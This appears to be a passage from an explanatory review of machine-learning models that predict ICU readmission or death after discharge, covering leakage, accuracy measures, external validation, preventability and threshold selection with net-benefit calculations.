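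In this case the codes added almost nothing to accuracy. A version of the model without notes had an AUROC of 0.825 with the codes and 0.824 without them, and the best version with notes reached 0.829. Most of the accuracy came from background facts such as age, type of unit and number of moves between wards before intensive care. Patients who returned had made 4.4 such moves on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. This gap is suspiciously large, because a count that accidentally included later moves would reveal which patients returned. Removing the number of moves and the waiting time in the emergency department together did not lower the AUROC. But Zhang and colleagues removed only one group of inputs at a time, which can't expose a leak shared by several groups.

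Information can also leak from test patients into the training data. Barriga-Gallegos, Ríos-Vásquez and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning*, replaced each category, such as the unit a patient came from, with the readmission rate among patients in that category. If only one patient came from a unit, that rate would be the patient's own outcome. To avoid this, they calculated each patient's rate only from other patients in the training data. They also used only facts available at the time of transfer.

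### How accurate the models are

In *Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction*, Koumantakis, Colombi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to March 2025, which contained 49 neural network models. The 11 studies they could combine had a mean AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.84). This mean is a poor guide to how a new model will perform, because the studies used different outcomes and time windows, and chance did not explain 99.9% of the variation in their results.

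Koumantakis and colleagues found a substantial risk of bias. Few studies gave enough detail for others to reproduce the model, few tested it in another hospital, and most used the same few American databases. They judged the evidence too weak to support clinical use.

Models for patients with one disease did much better, with a mean AUROC of 0.92. Ruppert, Loftus and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Modeling for Readmission to Intensive Care*, saw a similar pattern in 33 earlier studies, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. They argue that similar patients deteriorate in similar ways, and that readmission is harder to predict from the combined data of many hospitals because hospitals allocate beds differently. Narrow models may also score higher because they fit patterns found only at one hospital. Ruppert and colleagues think this unlikely, since most of the high-scoring studies had over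 1,000 patients and nearly all included some validation. However, most validation in their review was internal, and testing a model at the hospital where it was developed can't show whether it relies on patterns found only there.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for 30-day readmission, one of the higher results for a general ICU population, with in-hospital deaths counted as not readmitted. However, a fifth of the patients were newborns, of whom only 3.6% returned, against 11.6% of the rest. In about 20% of the patient pairs used to calculate the AUROC, the model therefore had to rank an older patient who returned above a newborn who did not, which is easy. The vital signs also came from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the low AUROC of vital signs alone (0.62) that such measurements are of little use for predicting readmission over the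 following month. A simpler explanation may be that they used the wrong two days for a discharge decision.

Zhang and colleagues also report a PR-AUC of 0.44. This is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. The AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it can look good even when most flags are wrong. The PR-AUC falls when false positives greatly outnumber true ones. Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, here about 0.105, so 0.44 is roughly four times the value from guessing. At the threshold they chose, the model would flag about 114 of every 1,000 patients, including 52 of the 105 who would return.

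A PR-AUC is hard to interpret without the base rate, because the PR-AUC expected from random guessing equals the base rate. Heo and colleagues' network had a PR-AUC of 0.38 in Boston, lower than Zhang's, but only 6.8% of the patients there had the outcome, so its PR-AUC was nearly six times that of guessing.

Neither measure tests calibration, and Zhang's model is poorly calibrated. Because returns were rare, training gave each one about nine times the normal weight. This raised the average estimated risk to 40%, although only about one patient in ten returned. The estimates had a mean squared error of 0.166, worse than the 0.094 that would come from giving every patient the base rate. Doctors could use the model to rank patients, but its percentages would need correcting before they were displayed.

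### The same model in another hospital

iREAD is a Korean model that averages the outputs of a recurrent network and a gradient-boosting program. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter validation of a machine learning model*, trained it on patients of Seoul National University Hospital from 2007 to 2018. It uses 30 routine inputs. They then tested it on that hospital's patients from 2019 to 2021 and on two American databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The title promises readmission within 48 hours, but the outcome also includes death on the ward and a new order there against resuscitation. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in Seoul and Boston and 4.8% in eICU. The table gives the AUROCs for this outcome, including those of APACHE II, a general score of illness severity.

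| Model or score | Seoul, later years | MIMIC-III (Boston) | eICU (208 US hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iREAD | 0.771 | 0.726 | 0.686 |
| Random forest (many separate trees) | 0.739 | 0.607 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression | 0.656 | 0.696 | 0.650 |
| APACHE II | 0.589 | 0.700 | 0.676 |
| SWIFT | 0.607 | 0.646 | 0.646 |

iREAD came first everywhere, but its lead over APACHE II shrank from 0.18 in Seoul to 0.01 in the eICU hospitals. The random forest did well at home and fell behind plain logistic regression in both American databases. Lim and colleagues also call the calibration almost perfect. In Seoul, though, the average gap between estimated and observed risk was 4.7 percentage points, twice the base rate, even after a correction for the rarity of the outcome.

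Heo and colleagues trained their network and a logistic regression model in Boston to predict readmission or death within 7 days. The network scored higher there, at 0.802 compared with 0.769, but in the Korean hospital the two were nearly equal, at 0.756 for the network and 0.759 for logistic regression. Further training on half of the Korean data raised the network's score only to 0.765. A complex model can pick up more detail, but some of that detail seems specific to the hospital where it was trained.

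A model can also lose accuracy when it is used at a hospital 40 kilometres away. Pacmed Critical's original model had an AUROC of 0.78 in Amsterdam for readmission or death within 7 days. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) tested it on Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019 and got 0.72. Patients at the two university hospitals were similar in age, sex and use of drugs that support blood pressure. But Leiden's patients had more planned operations and shorter ICU stays, and the staff recorded some measurements, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, at a different frequency.

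The researchers then trained the same type of model on Leiden's own data, and the AUROC rose to 0.79. Training only on data from 2011 to 2015 gave the same result for 2018 and 2019, so the gain did not depend on training on data from the test years. Retraining may not explain the whole gain, because the Leiden model also had new inputs, including the patient's specialty and details of dialysis. Two of the researchers had funding from Pacmed, and the findings are consistent with its practice of training a separate model for each hospital.

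De Hond and colleagues recalibrated the Amsterdam model for Leiden with isotonic regression, which replaces each estimate with the observed rate among patients with similar estimates and never reverses their order. The percentages were then right on average, but the AUROC was still 0.72. Recalibration can correct an estimate from 10% to 6%. To rank patients better, the hospital needs a new model, which requires several years of its own records. Dam and colleagues later repeated this kind of model exchange among three Dutch hospitals.

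### Is there a ceiling?

Even a model that estimated every patient's risk exactly would not reach an AUROC of 1. Suppose half of the patients have a true readmission risk of 3% and the other half 11%. A model that separates the two halves perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 0.65, because many patients in the 11% group are not readmitted and some in the 3% group are. A higher AUROC would require information that distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients within each half, and that information may not exist on the day of discharge.

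Badawi and Breslow's 2012 results suggest that readmission is harder to predict than death. Their model for death within 48 hours reached an AUROC of 0.92, while the one for readmission within 48 hours reached 0.71. A small sample does not explain the weaker result, since the data covered over 700,000 patients. They argue that death depends mostly on the patient's body, while readmission also depends on a doctor's decision, which varies with local criteria and the care on the ward. Patients who went to an intermediate care unit instead of a ward had 36% lower odds of readmission than others with the same predicted risk. Very high white cell counts were associated with more deaths but fewer readmissions, perhaps because some of these patients died before they could return.

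The 0.92 may overstate the death model's accuracy. Patients who were still on a ventilator in their last 24 hours in intensive care, with no daily attempt to take them off it, had odds of dying about 70 times those of patients breathing on their own. Doctors seem unlikely to have discharged such patients expecting them to recover. Badawi and Breslow excluded patients with recorded limits on treatment, but they acknowledge that some limits may have gone unrecorded. If so, the model was partly predicting decisions to let patients die. This is unlikely to be the only reason death was easier to predict than readmission, since an ordinary severity score in the Greek unit also predicted death much better.

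Fourteen years later, Barriga-Gallegos and colleagues cite the same gap as a sign that the ceiling "lies in the outcome itself". Their own study covers readmission within 7 days at a public hospital in Viña del Mar, Chile. Five types of model had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on the model and its tuning. Logistic regression did best, at 0.752, without any vital signs or laboratory results. Far richer models do little better, which seems to support a ceiling, but the study is too small to be strong evidence. It had 371 patients and only 41 readmissions, 23 of which the researchers had added from earlier months to have enough cases. With only the 18 from the main study period, an AUROC of 0.70 would have had a margin of error of about 0.14 either way.

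Retraining in Leiden added 0.07, so some models clearly perform below whatever limit exists. But for a general ICU population, none of the newer models exceeded 0.76 for outcomes within 7 days when tested in a hospital not used to develop them. iREAD also predicted events within 48 hours less accurately than later ones in all three datasets (0.77 against 0.83 in Seoul). This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that early returns depend more on the circumstances of the discharge, which models rarely include as inputs. Heo and colleagues and the Chilean team both report that their models lacked bed occupancy, and the Chilean team also lists nurse staffing.

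## False negatives: patients rated low risk who return or die

In a new hospital, these models miss many of the patients who return or die. In the made-up unit with 1,000 discharges, the tool misses 35 of the 70 patients who return or die. Doctors who reviewed those 35 cases would find several reasons for the low risk estimates, and a better model would have helped with only some of them.

### Unforeseeable events and unrecorded signs

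Some patients leave intensive care in good condition and then have an unpredictable complication, such as a sudden blood clot in the lung. *Readmissions to a Surgical Intensive Care Unit* describes complications after a well-timed discharge as often hard to predict. Santamaria, Duke and colleagues (2017) report in *Readmissions to Intensive Care* that, across 40 ICUs in Australia and New Zealand, 60% of readmitted patients had a different main diagnosis the second time.

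But clinicians sometimes expect a new diagnosis. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* (Vollam, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) describes an elderly patient with severe lung disease who spent a day in intensive care after major abdominal surgery. The ICU team thought pneumonia was likely and planned to give antibiotics at the first sign of trouble. The patient developed pneumonia and died of it on the ward. A count of new diagnoses would include a case like this, so the 60% figure overstates how often the problem was unforeseeable.

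In other cases staff notice a warning sign that the model has no input for. Disturbed sleep may be one such sign, since night nurses can see it but vital signs and blood tests don't record it. *Development of a Nomogram for Predicting ICU Readmission* covers 1,400 patients with an unplanned ICU admission, of whom 113 returned within 7 days of leaving. Of those who returned, 64% had a sleep disorder, compared with 15% of the others. Disturbed sleep alone, used as a flag, would therefore have a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 85%, both better than the made-up tool's. That is surprisingly good for a single bedside observation, but other hospitals would need to replicate the result before anyone relied on it.

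A model can also become outdated when a hospital starts recording new measurements. D'Hondt, Ashby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, interviewed 40 people from hospitals and medical technology companies, then tested how the problems raised in the interviews affected two models. In one scenario, a hospital buys new equipment, and the old model ignores the new measurements. Each problem they tested could greatly reduce accuracy, depending on the model.

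### Stability that depends on treatment

A patient's blood pressure may be normal only because a pump is delivering a drug that raises it. Another patient's oxygen level may be normal because a nurse clears mucus from the airway every two hours. A model that uses the measurements without the treatments will rate both patients as stable, even though the treatments stop at discharge.

Hospitals can partly solve this by including treatments as model inputs. Drug doses and ventilator settings are usually in the record, and Pacmed Critical uses the settings of organ-support machines. Nursing work is harder to capture. In the nomogram study, 27% of the patients who returned had needed suctioning to clear their airways, compared with 12% of the others. Ward nurses have much less time for suctioning than ICU nurses.

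Care after discharge can also mask risk in the training data. If doctors usually send frail patients to an intermediate care unit, fewer of those patients return, and the model learns that such patients have a moderate risk. A doctor who relies on that estimate to send a frail patient to an ordinary ward removes the extra care that kept the risk down.

Remoundou and colleagues studied a related problem with the length of the ICU stay, which is itself a kind of treatment. Of the 53,639 patients in their MIMIC-IV data, 11.5% returned to intensive care within 30 days. Patients who returned had stayed longer the first time, because sicker patients need more time. A model that learns only this association will rate patients with short stays as lower risk, even those who left quickly because the unit needed the bed.

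To separate the effect of the length of stay from that of the underlying illness, the researchers first used Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm for detecting links between variables that could come from a hidden common cause. They found such links between readmission and most of the inputs, including length of stay and number of medications. They then used a causal forest, which compares similar patients who stayed for different lengths of time, to estimate how a longer stay would change each patient's risk. On average, a longer stay lowered the 30-day risk by 3.8 percentage points. Finally, they added each patient's estimate as an input to two models, a gradient boosting model and a recurrent neural network.

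With the extra input, the AUROC of the gradient-boosting model rose from 0.65 to 0.69, while the network's stayed at about 0.73. The number of missed patients did not clearly fall. Out of every 1,000 patients, 115 returned, and the network missed 47 of them without the extra input and 49 with it. The published figures for gradient boosting conflict. The text implies a rise from 68 missed patients to 81, but the results table implies a fall to 61.

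The 3.8-point figure also needs caution, because Remoundou and colleagues do not state how much longer a stay it refers to. If it means one day, an extra day for everyone would prevent a third of all returns, which is hard to believe. They call their causal estimates hypotheses that need testing. Their models also had no vital signs or organ-support data, so the models could not have identified a patient whose blood pressure was normal only because of a drug. The study is still a useful warning that an input can reflect a doctor's decision as much as the patient's condition.

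### Estimates just under the threshold

In the made-up example, if the estimates are well calibrated and follow the two bell curves, the threshold lies just under 10%. Of the 35 missed patients, 14 have estimates below 5%, 14 between 5% and 8%, and 7 between 8% and the threshold.

Those last 7 patients have an above-average risk, since the base rate is 7%. If the screen shows only whether a patient is flagged, a patient at 9% looks the same as one at 2%. Showing the percentage avoids this. Lowering the threshold to 8% would also catch these 7, but it would wrongly flag more patients.

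### When a miss harms the patient

It is tempting to count all 35 missed patients as harmed by the tool. For any one of them, that conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Someone could have prevented the return or death.
2. A flag would have led staff to do something that prevented it.
3. The low estimate made the patient's care worse than it would have been without the tool.

If a flag would have saved a patient but the low risk estimate didn't change their care, the patient missed a possible benefit and fared no worse than they would have without the tool. Such misses are a reason to want a better tool, but counting them as harm would make any imperfect tool look worse than having none.

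### How many returns and deaths are preventable

Reviewers have judged about one in ten ICU readmissions preventable. *Incidence and Etiology of Potentially Preventable ICU Readmissions* (2016) covers 136 unplanned returns within 48 hours at an American academic hospital. Two investigators read each patient's chart, rated preventability on a standard scale and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 16 of the returns preventable, or 12% (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). They attributed six of these to failures in hospital systems, six to errors in managing the patient and one to a diagnostic error. Of the 674 returns studied by Santamaria and colleagues, which included some after 48 hours, 8.9% were preventable.

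The 16 patients with preventable returns tended to have shorter ICU stays than the others (2 days versus 3) and to come back sooner (after 17 hours versus 24). The numbers are small and the differences borderline. If the differences are real, a model that lowers the risk estimate for short stays does so for some of the patients whom a later discharge might have helped.

The best evidence on deaths comes from Vollam and colleagues, who reviewed 300 consecutive deaths on the wards of three English hospitals after intensive care. Fifty of these patients had left the ICU for end-of-life care. Of the other 250 deaths, the reviewers judged 20 (8%) probably avoidable, meaning a better than even chance, and 65 (26%) at least slightly avoidable. They judged none definitely avoidable.

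Estimates of preventability vary more for 30-day returns to any hospital bed. Reviewers judged 13% of 430 such returns preventable in *Preventability of unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge* and 28% of 481 in *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews*. Differences in patients and methods may each explain some of the gap. According to *How do studies assess the preventability of readmissions?*, most studies did not explicitly define preventability, and one gave its reviewers no specific guidelines.

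Chart reviewers know how each case ended, which makes mistakes easier to see and could make these figures too high. For judging a prediction tool, however, they could also be too low. A reviewer looking for errors may call a return unpreventable if staff acted sensibly on what they knew, even though a correct warning would have given them more to act on. Vollam and colleagues also reviewed only care after ICU discharge, so they could have missed deaths that began with a mistake in the ICU.

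At a rate of 8% to 12%, three or four of the 35 missed cases would be preventable. Even at 26%, the broadest figure for deaths, only nine would be.

### Whether a flag would have helped

Staff can respond to a flag by keeping the patient another night, moving them to an intermediate care unit or monitoring them more closely on the ward. There is little good evidence that any of these prevents readmissions or deaths. *Variation in rates of ICU readmissions and post-ICU in-hospital mortality* compares 75 Dutch ICUs using data from 38,498 admissions. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the discharge practices in its questionnaire was associated with fewer readmissions or deaths. The practices may still help, because the study compared whole units, and staff can often skip a practice that their unit has on paper.

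Closer watching on the ward usually means visits from ICU nurses or doctors, known as outreach or follow-up. *Non-pharmacological post-intensive care interventions to improve patient outcome following critical illness* (Gustafson, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) found 202 reports on non-drug care after intensive care. Of these, 31 were randomised trials, and only five of those trials tested outreach or follow-up. In one of the five, a liaison nurse in Iran made no difference to patients' vital signs or length of stay after intensive care, but the trial had only 85 patients. *Transition of care at discharge from the Intensive Care Unit* cites a 2014 meta-analysis that linked follow-up programmes to fewer ICU readmissions, but notes that individual studies disagree.

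Extra care can be dangerous. Gustafson and colleagues include an American trial of extra food for patients with acute lung injury. The researchers stopped it early because 40% of the patients given extra food died in hospital, compared with 16% of the others.

The most striking result in favour of outreach comes from a Romanian hospital. *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* (Toma, Bedreag and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,518 surgical patients from 2023 with 8,638 from 2024, when a specialist and two junior doctors began visiting patients in the first days after intensive care. Hospital mortality fell from 8.0% to 5.3%. The team was probably not responsible for the whole fall, because it would have had to prevent about 230 deaths in a year. Only about 1,100 of the 2024 patients had been in intensive care, though the team also saw other ward patients who worried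 staff. The typical ward stay also rose from 4 days to 7, so other things had probably changed. The study had no consistent data on patients' other illnesses or the urgency of their operations.

ICU readmissions did not fall in that study. Among patients who had been in intensive care, 10.1% returned in 2023 and 11.7% in 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. Toma and colleagues suggest that the team recognised trouble and sent patients back sooner. If so, a quick return can save the patient, even though it is labelled as a bad outcome in a model's data.

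The English deaths show that ward care had much room for improvement. Of the 250 patients, 168 had left intensive care after 4 p.m. or before 9 a.m. Of the 185 who needed a nutrition plan, 76 had none. A new infection caused or threatened sepsis in 150 patients, and in 50 of these cases staff did not complete the standard set of six treatment steps. Reviewers rated care as poor or very poor in all 20 probably avoidable deaths. But they gave the same rating to the care of 8 of the 20 survivors they checked, so poor care alone does not prove that a death was avoidable.

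Visits did not reliably fix these problems. Follow-up staff saw 83% of the patients who later died and discharged a third of those from the service on the first day. One frail patient developed low blood pressure on the ward. A consultant reviewed the patient but did not address it, and the outreach service stopped its visits. The patient later died after suspected sepsis and a suspected heart attack, though the reviewers thought survival was unlikely anyway.

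The patient with lung disease is an even clearer test of whether a flag leads to action. That patient left intensive care on a weekend evening with a high early warning score, a ward measure of abnormal vital signs. The ICU team already knew the risk and had planned for it, but the plan was missing from the discharge document. Nobody gave the right antibiotics until the third day. A high risk estimate would have given the ICU team no new information, and it could have helped only if it had reached the ward together with the plan.

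### Adding caution or speeding up discharge

How the hospital uses the tool mostly determines whether a low estimate makes care worse. If doctors decide who can leave before they look at the estimate, a flag can postpone a discharge or add a follow-up visit, but the 35 missed patients, whose estimates were low, get the same care they would have had without the tool.

This no longer holds if staff take time from unflagged patients to give it to flagged ones. Staff at the English hospitals visited most patients after they left intensive care. If such a hospital used a model to limit visits to flagged patients, everyone else would lose a visit, including the patients the model missed.

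Other tools are meant to shorten ICU stays. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* describes a model for a medical ICU, trained on data from patients treated from 2015 to 2019. It was developed because doctors often recognise late that a patient can leave. Every hour, it predicts whether the patient could leave without being readmitted or dying within 72 hours. A favourable prediction becomes a reason to discharge the patient. If the patient then bleeds on the ward on a night they would otherwise have spent in intensive care, the false negative has harmed them directly.

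Past records cannot show how large this harm would be, because the patients in them left when their doctors thought they were ready. In the made-up unit, the 779 unflagged patients have a 4.5% risk when they leave at the usual time. If each left a day earlier and this raised their risk by one percentage point, the unit would free 779 bed-days, but about eight more patients would return or die. A test on old records would count those eight as correct predictions, because they did well after their actual, later discharge.

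### Why a negative predictive value of 99% proves little

A high negative predictive value does not by itself prove that unflagged patients are safe to leave the ICU. In *Machine learning prediction of unexpected readmission or death after discharge*, Tschoellitsch, Maletzky and colleagues (2024) studied adults admitted to the ICUs of Kepler University Hospital in Linz, Austria, between 2010 and 2019. They trained models on the hospital's own data or on MIMIC-IV to predict unplanned ICU readmission or death within 48 hours. The best models had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.618 for SWIFT, and a negative predictive value of 0.990. They concluded that the models could identify patients who will not return or die within 48 hours.

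Of the unflagged patients, 99 out of 100 did well, but nearly all patients do well in the first 48 hours anyway. As in the made-up unit, the fair comparison is with flagging nobody, which gives a figure of 100% minus the base rate. Flagging patients at random gives the same figure on average.

The abstract of the Linz study gives no base rate, so comparing its models with flagging nobody requires an estimate. In Amagai and colleagues' American data, 3.4% of patients had an unplanned return within 48 hours, not counting deaths on the ward. Flagging nobody would therefore give a negative predictive value of 0.966. The rate in Linz was probably lower. At a base rate of 3.4% and an AUROC of 0.72, a model whose estimates follow the two bell curves could reach 0.990 only by flagging about seven in ten patients. If the Linz models instead had the made-up tool's sensitivity of 50% and specificity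 of 80%, a negative predictive value of 0.990 would imply a base rate of 1.6%, and flagging nobody would give 0.984.

The table applies that sensitivity and specificity to both of these base rates and to the made-up unit's 7%.

| Base rate | Negative predictive value, nobody flagged | Negative predictive value, with the tool | Patients missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 35 |
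| 3.4% | 96.6% | 97.8% | 17 |
| 1.6% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 8 |

In every row, the tool misses half of the patients who have the outcome, yet its negative predictive value rises to 99% as the outcome becomes rarer. A hospital should therefore ask for the sensitivity, and for the risk among unflagged patients compared with the risk among all patients. In the last row, the risk is 10 in 1,000 among unflagged patients and 16 in 1,000 among all patients. This difference is real, but it doesn't allow a doctor to assure any unflagged patient that they will not return.

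### When a low estimate outweighs a nurse's worry

Even a tool meant only to add caution can do harm if a doctor ignores a colleague's concern because the estimated risk is low. Hospitals generally treat such concern as useful information. Toma and colleagues note that most rapid response protocols let staff call the team because a clinician is worried, as well as for abnormal vital signs. Nobody knows how often doctors dismiss a colleague's concern at ICU discharge because of a low estimate, but the fear is reasonable because people tend to trust a machine's output too much.

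A 4% estimate is an average over all patients with the same recorded values, whether or not a nurse was worried about them. It therefore doesn't show that a nurse's worry about one of them is unfounded, though it is easy to read it that way. Suppose nurses worry about one in ten of the patients rated at 4%, and those patients return or die four times as often as the rest. Their risk is then about 12%, and that of the others about 3%. The model is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but the patients nurses worry about belong above the threshold.

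This depends on what the nurse is worried about. If the concern is a high urea level and the model uses urea, the estimate already reflects it and can reasonably reassure them both. If the concern is a weak cough and the model has no input for coughing, the 4% estimate gives the doctor no reason to dismiss it. When the estimate is low but the nurse is worried, the doctor should ask what the nurse has noticed and check whether the model has any data on it.

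## False positives and where to set the threshold

A hospital can miss fewer patients with the same model by lowering the threshold. In the made-up unit with 1,000 discharges, the tool flagged everyone with a risk estimate of about 10% or more. Lowering the threshold to about 6.5% raises sensitivity from 50% to 70% and reduces specificity from 80% to 62%.

| | Threshold near 10% | Threshold near 6.5% |
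|---|---|---|
| Patients caught | 35 | 49 |
| Patients missed | 35 | 21 |
| Patients wrongly flagged | 186 | 353 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 12% |

The lower threshold catches 14 more patients but wrongly flags 167 more, about 12 extra false positives for each extra patient caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff do when they see a flag.

### What a wrong flag costs

Suppose the doctor responds to every flag by keeping the patient in intensive care for one more night. A wrongly flagged patient sleeps badly among the alarms, has another day's exposure to hospital infections and starts rehabilitation a day late. The harm from one extra night is usually small for one patient. But over the roughly nine months that 1,000 discharges take, the lower threshold would use 353 bed-days on people who were ready to leave, enough to fill more than one bed for the whole period.

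The financial cost of an extra ICU night is easy to overestimate. According to *Is critical care ready for an economic surrogate endpoint?*, the last days of an ICU stay have similar variable costs to the first days on the ward, because the expensive treatment comes early. Pricing those last days at the ICU average therefore greatly exaggerates the savings from a shorter stay. By the same reasoning, keeping a patient who is nearly ready to leave for an extra night costs the hospital little if the bed would otherwise be empty.

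When the unit is full, delaying a discharge mostly harms people other than the patient who stays. Van der Meijden (2021) notes in *Explainable AI for Predicting ICU Readmission* that the delay affects other patients who need intensive care. One of them may be in the emergency department with septic shock, or at home waiting for an operation that the hospital has postponed for lack of an ICU bed. A study that follows only the discharged patients will miss this harm.

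A flag can also lead to a much smaller intervention, such as a visit from an ICU nurse on the ward the next day. A wrongly flagged patient loses almost nothing from the visit and may benefit if the nurse notices a missed dose. But the visit takes the nurse's time, and wrong flags also use up staff attention.

Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, propose a different action for each level of risk. Their Taiwanese model predicts return to the same hospital within 30 days of discharge, not readmission to the ICU. They sorted 21,081 discharges into four tiers, with return rates of 6.5%, 18.5%, 47.3% and 81.1% from lowest to highest. They suggest routine follow-up for the lowest tier and a review by several disciplines for the highest, but nobody has yet acted on the tiers.

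Po and colleagues set their cut-offs so that about half of patients fall in the lowest tier and 5% in the highest. They describe the tiers as a way to plan workload, not as treatment thresholds. Fixing the number of flags makes sense when a hospital has a limited number of nurses, but it does not show whether visiting the last patient on the list is worthwhile.

### When acting is worthwhile

Let C be the cost of acting on one patient, and L the average loss that acting avoids in a patient who would otherwise return or die. For a patient with risk r, the expected saving is r × L. Acting is worthwhile when this exceeds C, which means when

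r > C / L

The right threshold is p = C / L, where C is the resources an intervention uses per patient and L is its expected benefit for a patient who would otherwise return to the ICU or die, both in the same unit. Suppose a hospital values preventing one return or death as highly as 100 ICU bed-days. An extra night in the ICU uses one bed-day. If it prevents one in ten of the returns and deaths that would otherwise happen, L is 10 bed-days and p is 10%. A ward visit by a nurse uses the equivalent of a tenth of a bed-day. If it prevents one in 50 returns and deaths, L is 2 bed-days and p is 5%. With the same model, this hospital should send a nurse to every patient whose predicted risk is at least 5%, but delay discharge only when the risk is at least 10%.

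The estimate of L, the share of returns that an extra night prevents, is the weak point because nobody has measured it. One in ten is optimistic, since reviewers judged only about one in ten returns preventable by any means. If the true figure is one in 20, the threshold for an extra night doubles to 20%. L can also differ between two patients with the same risk. Another night may help a patient whose breathing is still improving but do nothing for one with end-stage heart failure. A readmission model can't distinguish these patients because its developers trained it to predict readmission, not the effect of a longer stay.

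The surveyed doctors would have postponed a discharge only at a much higher risk of readmission. In the made-up unit, a threshold at the Amsterdam median of 20% would catch 11 of the 70 patients and wrongly flag about 30. A threshold at the Leiden median of 40% would flag about two patients in 1,000, one of them correctly. Perhaps the doctors believed that an extra night seldom helps, or overestimated how often patients are readmitted.

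### Net benefit and decision curves

To compare thresholds across a whole group, a hospital has to add up gains and losses. A wrong flag costs C. A correct flag gains L − C, because the hospital pays for the action there too. When p = C / L, the ratio of this cost to this gain is p / (1 − p). *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) reaches the same ratio by finding the risk at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. If each correct flag counts as 1, then

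net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrong ones and n the number of patients. At p = 10% the ratio is 1/9, so nine wrong flags cancel one correct flag. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) gives the same example for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A doctor who prescribes them from a 10% cardiovascular risk is treating the benefit to one person who would have had an event as equal to the harm to nine who would not.

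The table gives the net benefit of four policies in the made-up unit.

| Policy | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Net benefit at p = 5% | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold near 10% | 35 | 186 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Threshold near 6.5% | 49 | 353 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Flag everybody | 70 | 930 | 0.021 | −0.033 |

A net benefit of 0.030 is equivalent to catching 30 patients in every 1,000 with no wrong flags. The lower threshold is better for ward visits (p = 5%) and the higher one for extra nights (p = 10%). Of the 181 extra patients whom the lower threshold flags, 14 (7.7%) return or die, a risk high enough to justify a visit but not an extra night.

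These figures count patients caught, most of whom would return or die even with an extra night. If the extra night prevents one in ten of these returns or deaths, the higher threshold uses 221 bed-days to prevent 3.5, or 63 bed-days each. The hospital was willing to use 100 bed-days to prevent one. The lower threshold would use another 181 bed-days to prevent 1.4 more, or 129 each.

Hospitals often cannot agree on p. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) notes that researchers usually base p on clinical knowledge and practice instead of calculating it, and that when p is uncertain they can plot the net benefit over a range of values as a decision curve. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* explains that the threshold moves with p. At p = 5%, the model therefore flags everyone with an estimate of at least 5%. In the made-up unit, this threshold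 correctly flags 56 patients, wrongly flags 465 and gives a net benefit of 0.032, slightly more than either threshold in the table.

The plot normally includes the net benefit of flagging everybody and of flagging nobody, which can show that a hospital does not need the tool. If visits took so little effort that p was 2%, the tool would have a net benefit of 0.052, compared with 0.051 for visiting everybody, so the hospital might as well do that.

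A threshold of this kind only works if the risk estimates are right. OLVG's model overestimated risk when Dam and colleagues ran it on Amsterdam UMC's patients. A doctor there who meant to act at a 10% risk would often have acted when the actual risk was about 6%, which means accepting nearly 16 false alarms for each correct flag instead of nine.

Decision curves can also overstate a model's benefit if the outcome includes readmissions that nobody should prevent. In Po and colleagues' data, the model had a higher net benefit than flagging everybody or nobody at every p from 5% to 50%. But 74% of the patients labelled as planned admissions or discharges came back within 30 days, many of them presumably for booked treatment. The calculation counts each returning patient the model flags as a true positive, even if the return was planned. When Po and colleagues removed all the patients labelled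 as planned and refitted the model, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.726.

### What the usual cut-offs imply

Developers seldom choose thresholds this way. Parsons, Blythe and colleagues (2023) write in *Integrating economic considerations into cutpoint selection may help align clinical decision support* that the usual methods optimise measures such as sensitivity and specificity but do not account for what happens to patients after a right or wrong classification. Even when nobody has chosen a trade-off, every cut-off still implies how many wrong flags are acceptable to avoid one missed patient.

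Many programs use a threshold of 50% by default. For a well-calibrated model, this is correct only if the harm of a wrong flag equals the benefit of a correct one. In the made-up unit, a 50% threshold would flag almost nobody.

Many researchers pick the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For a calibrated model, that threshold equals the base rate. This choice treats one correct flag as worth 13 wrong ones in a hospital with a 7% readmission rate and 49 in a hospital with a 2% rate, even though readmission is no worse for a patient in the second hospital.

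Zhang and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

FN is the number of missed patients. The denominator of F1 equals the number of patients flagged plus the number with the outcome. Flagging one more patient with risk r adds 2r to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if r is more than half the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 for a calibrated model is therefore half the highest F1 it can reach. A more accurate model reaches a higher F1 and so has a higher threshold, even though the harm of missing a patient is the same.

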